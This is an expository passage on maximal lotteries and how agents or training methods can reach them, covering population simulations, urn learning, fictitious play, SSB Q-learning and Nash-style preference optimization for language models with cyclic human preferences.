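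Brandt describes the same process for any fixed set of winning probabilities, so the comparisons can all come from one agent. Suppose the agent in the running example can run thousands of copies of a, b and c. In each round, two randomly chosen copies play a match, and the loser becomes a copy of the winner.

If p gives the current shares of the three types, a match changes the number of copies of x by 2p(x)φ(x,p) on average. A type tends to grow when it beats the current population and shrink when it loses. At the maximal lottery, all three types tie with the population, so none tends to grow or shrink.

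Brandt simulated the process with these winning probabilities and 3,000 copies, all of which began as a. The simulation ran for 300,000 rounds, and each round was a match with probability 98% and a mutation with probability 2%. The population approached the maximal lottery, which corresponds to 500 copies of a, 1,000 of b and 1,500 of c. (The caption in the draft misprints the last number as 2,500.)

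Without mutations, the shares in an infinitely large population would circle around the maximal lottery forever without getting closer. In a finite population, chance would eliminate one type after another, and Brandt notes that a single type would be certain to take over eventually. Mutations bring lost types back, but they also pull the population slightly towards equal shares. At a mutation rate of 2%, gains and losses balance at about 505, 980 and 1,515 copies.

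The mutation rate must therefore be low, and the population must be large enough for that rate. Brandt (2022), in a talk with the same title as the paper, states that for any margin of error, every sufficiently low mutation rate has a population size above which the long-run frequencies of the winners are within that margin of a maximal lottery, with probability 1. This holds for any starting population. The population itself is also close to a maximal lottery most of the time.

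This process suits an agent that can hold matches but doesn't know the winning probabilities, because the agent never has to estimate them. If the agent instead always kept the successor it prefers, its comparisons would have a direction but no strength, and the population would approach equal shares. To take account of strengths, an agent that weighs several criteria can pick one at random for each comparison, with probabilities equal to the weights. Brandt's talk includes an example with twelve voters whose rankings match the criterion weights used earlier, so it has the same maximal lottery as the running example. Picking a new criterion for each of many comparisons leads to the maximal lottery, whereas picking a criterion once and adopting its favourite gives a defeated lottery.

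The share of each type settles, but individual copies keep changing type. Even when the population matches the maximal lottery exactly, about 11 of every 18 matches are between different types, and each of these changes one copy's type. To end up with one successor, the agent would have to stop the process, keep a random copy and shut down the rest, which amounts to drawing from an approximate maximal lottery.

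### One agent facing random challengers

An agent without a population would not reach the maximal lottery by applying the same rule to itself. In each round it would face a random challenger, with a, b and c equally likely, and become the challenger if it lost the match.

When the agent is a, only c can replace it, with probability 5/6 per match. When it is b, it always loses to a and loses to c with probability 1/3. When it is c, it loses to a with probability 1/6 and to b with probability 2/3. In the long run the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it:

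- For b: (4/3) × time as b = (2/3) × time as c
- For a: (5/6) × time as a = time as b + (1/6) × time as c

The agent therefore divides its time between being a, b and c in the ratio 8:5:10.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, random challengers | 8/23 | 5/23 | 10/23 |
| Maximal lottery | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first row, used as a lottery, loses to *c* by 11/69, or about 0.16. The agent spends too much time as *a* because a third of its challengers are *a*. In a population close to the maximal lottery, only a sixth would be.

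*Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (Laslier and Laslier, 2013) studies this kind of process when each pair of options always has the same winner. It shows that if the challengers are drawn from the maximal lottery, the agent's state will follow the maximal lottery too. This is also true with the probabilities in the running example. But to draw challengers this way, the agent would already need to have the maximal lottery.

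Laslier and Laslier replace the population with an urn that records past winners. The agent draws two options from the urn and adds a ball for the winner, so options that win often become more likely to be drawn again. The shares of options outside the support of the maximal lottery gradually shrink toward zero, but the shares of the others may keep cycling. If the agent instead draws three options, compares the first two and then compares the winner with the third, the shares converge to the maximal lottery with probability 1.

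A cycle of three options shows why the extra draw helps. Apart from random fluctuations, drawing pairs leaves the product of the three shares unchanged. This product is largest when the shares are equal, so shares that start unequal stay unequal. When the agent draws three options, the product rises until each share is 1/3. If it draws one ball of each type, the last one drawn always wins, and each type is equally likely to be last, so each is equally likely to gain a ball. Laslier and Laslier suggest that learning more slowly makes the process more stable.

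### Calculation and fictitious play

An agent that knows all its comparison strengths can find a maximal lottery with linear programming. Brandt points out that this is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, because any linear program can be turned into a symmetric zero-sum game. If there are a huge number of possible plans, even writing down the problem may take too long.

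Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, needs only a way to find the best reply to a given lottery. The agent keeps a record of its past choices, treats their frequencies as an opponent's lottery, and chooses whichever option does best against it. Suppose the agent in the running example starts with a and keeps its current choice whenever two options are equally good:

| Rounds | Times it chose a, b, c | Next choice | Worst defeat of the record |
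|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1, 0, 6 | b | 0.14 |
| 13 | 1, 6, 6 | a | 0.15 |
| 19 | 7, 6, 6 | c | 0.14 |
| 43 | 7, 6, 30 | b | 0.07 |
| 73 | 19, 24, 30 | c | 0.06 |
| 163 | 37, 54, 72 | c | 0.04 |

After 163 rounds the frequencies are 23%, 33% and 44%, which is fairly close to the maximal lottery. But the agent never settles on a choice, and instead picks c, then b, then a, in runs that tend to get longer. If it stopped after 163 rounds and adopted its next choice, it would become c.

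Gilbert and colleagues' SSB Q-learning adapts fictitious play for an agent that doesn't know where its actions will lead. It builds on a standard technique in which an agent learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action. The reward for an outcome is how strongly the agent prefers it to the past outcomes it has recorded. The agent updates its estimates quickly and the record slowly, so it has time to find a good reply to the record before the record changes much. It also acts at random in some episodes so that it tries everything.

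The frequencies in the record provably converge to those of an undefeated plan. The random episodes make the agent's actual results slightly worse, by an amount that depends on how often it explores. In an experiment with the three dice from the previous section, the method ran for 10 million steps with 10% exploration. The frequencies of the dice traced smaller and smaller triangles around a point close to the maximal lottery, while the die the agent considered best kept changing.

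Gilbert and colleagues also tested SSB Q-learning on a simulated car race in which driving faster increases the risk of elimination. It raced against three ordinary learning agents, each trained with a different penalty for being eliminated. It won 37% of its races against the strongest agent and lost 36%. Against the other two, it won 48% and 54% and lost 34% in both cases. An undefeated plan should at least break even against every opponent, and SSB Q-learning's plan did so against these three without anyone having to choose a penalty for it.

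### How many options an approximate lottery needs

A maximal lottery over a very large menu might use thousands of options or more. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) prove in *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* that a limited number is enough for a good approximation, however large the menu is. For any small ε, there is a list of about π/(8ε²) options, possibly with repeats, such that for any given option, on average at most a fraction 1/2 + ε of voters prefer it to a random choice from the list. For ε = 0.01, the list has about 3,927 entries. They report that independent work gave a bound of 5,227,032 for a similar but weaker guarantee.

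For an agent that ranks its possible successors on several criteria, the criteria replace the voters. Choosing at random from such a list of successors would lose to any other lottery by at most 0.02. The result doesn't cover every set of comparison strengths. In zero-sum games generally, the number of options needed can grow with the logarithm of the menu's size. The result may not cover strengths from matches between programs, since a set of rankings cannot always reproduce them.

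The theorem shows that an agent with millions of possible successors could, in principle, store a nearly undefeated lottery as a fairly short list. But it doesn't give the agent a quick way to find that list, because the proof constructs it by sampling from a maximal lottery.

### Language models and cyclic human preferences

Researchers have used these ideas to train language models on people's preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. These scores work like a utility function, so they cannot represent a cycle in the majority's preferences.

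*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) credits Munos and colleagues with the first formal treatment of non-transitive preferences in this setting, in 2023. Their approach, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts the probability that people will prefer one answer to another (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). The language model then learns a probability distribution over answers such that an answer drawn from it is preferred at least half the time to one drawn from any other distribution.

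*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model that fully achieves this aim is a maximal lottery over answers. The result holds even when some people are indifferent between two answers, provided they choose between them at random.

Researchers tested the idea by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for its favourite colour. For each experiment, they generated 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population, then trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), a variant of Nash learning.

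| Population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | One colour, always | Each colour about 33% of the time |

In the first population, a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours. RLHF chooses red because it favours the option that wins the most comparisons overall, and red wins 7 while blue wins 6. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, makes RLHF switch to blue. In the cycle, RLHF happened to settle on green, although the preferences did not favour any colour.

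The first two experiments are good evidence that SPO can find an option that beats all the others, but the third is weaker evidence that it can find the right lottery for a cycle. To encourage exploration, Maura-Rivero and colleagues rewarded the SPO model for varied answers and replaced 10% of each training batch with an even mix of the three colours. Both measures push the model towards equal probabilities, which were also the correct ones. A cycle with unequal strengths, such as the running example, would be a better test because its correct probabilities are unequal.

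These language models do not choose their own successors. The preferences belong to the people who compare their answers, and the developers decide how to train the models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) interprets a mixture over a cycle as a record of unresolved disagreement, but an agent with cyclic preferences may have no disagreement to record. A language model can also draw a new answer for every user, whereas an agent that adopts a successor may draw only once. The experiments therefore show that training can produce a maximal lottery in simple cases, but not that an AI system with cyclic preferences would choose one.

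### Whether the final model converges

Many learning methods guarantee only average-iterate convergence, meaning that the average of all the models produced during training approaches the maximal lottery. Under last-iterate convergence, which is stronger, the final model approaches it too. The table of fictitious play shows the difference, since the record of choices gets close to the maximal lottery while the latest choice is always a single successor.

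A developer who relied on the average would have to keep every past model and pick one at random for each answer. Zhou and colleagues say this would take too much storage and computing time for large language models. They list SPO among the methods that guarantee only that the average converges, and the algorithm, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe it, returns an equal mixture of all the models from training. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment with the cycle therefore gives no reason to expect the last model from such training to have settled.

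Other methods make the final model converge, usually by penalizing it for moving too far from a reference model, such as the one at the start of training. The penalty stops the cycling, but it also moves the final model away from the maximal lottery. Suppose the reference model chooses a, b and c with equal probability, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1 in Zhou and colleagues' formula. In the running example, the final model would then choose a with probability 0.235, b with 0.256 and c with 0.509. This model would be stable, but a model that always chose c would beat it by about 0.07.

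Zhou and colleagues' own method, EGPO, reduces the cycling by looking ahead. At each update, the model takes a trial step, checks how each answer would do against the resulting model, then goes back and uses those results to take the real step. With a fixed penalty, the final model approaches the penalized solution quickly. EGPO can also get as close as desired to the original maximal lottery, but the number of updates grows roughly in proportion to the accuracy required.

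Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that a similar method works without any penalty. In their example, three options form a cycle of equally strong preferences, and the process starts close to choosing one option with certainty. It oscillates at first, then its remaining error shrinks by a nearly constant factor with each update.

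The proof assumes that some maximal lottery gives every option a positive probability. This is true in any cycle of three options, but a language model can produce a vast number of answers, and the assumption fails if even one loses to all the others. The guaranteed speed of convergence also falls with the cube of the smallest probability in the lottery, other things being equal. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result that a broad class of methods, including theirs, can converge arbitrarily slowly even with two options.

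Both proofs assume that the algorithm can adjust the probability of each answer separately, which is not how a neural network works. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a more realistic setting and proves that the final model converges with high probability under simple self-play, in which a model learns by competing with itself. The analysis also points to a possible instability, so the paper adds a stabilizing step and tests the resulting method on language models.

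Learning from a limited number of human comparisons creates another difficulty. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard Nash learning can become exponentially less efficient as the penalty gets weaker, because the model does not explore enough. This is a serious obstacle because a weak penalty brings the solution close to the true maximal lottery. The paper's method explores more actively and avoids this exponential loss of efficiency.

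A method that guarantees only the average can still be enough for an agent choosing a successor. Suppose the agent plans to run fictitious play for 163 rounds. Before it begins, it can pick one round at random and commit to adopting whatever it chooses in that round. It then becomes a with probability 23%, b with 33% and c with 44%, without having to store earlier versions. It must pick the round in advance and keep to it, because if it looks at the current successor before deciding whether to stop, it is no longer drawing from the average.
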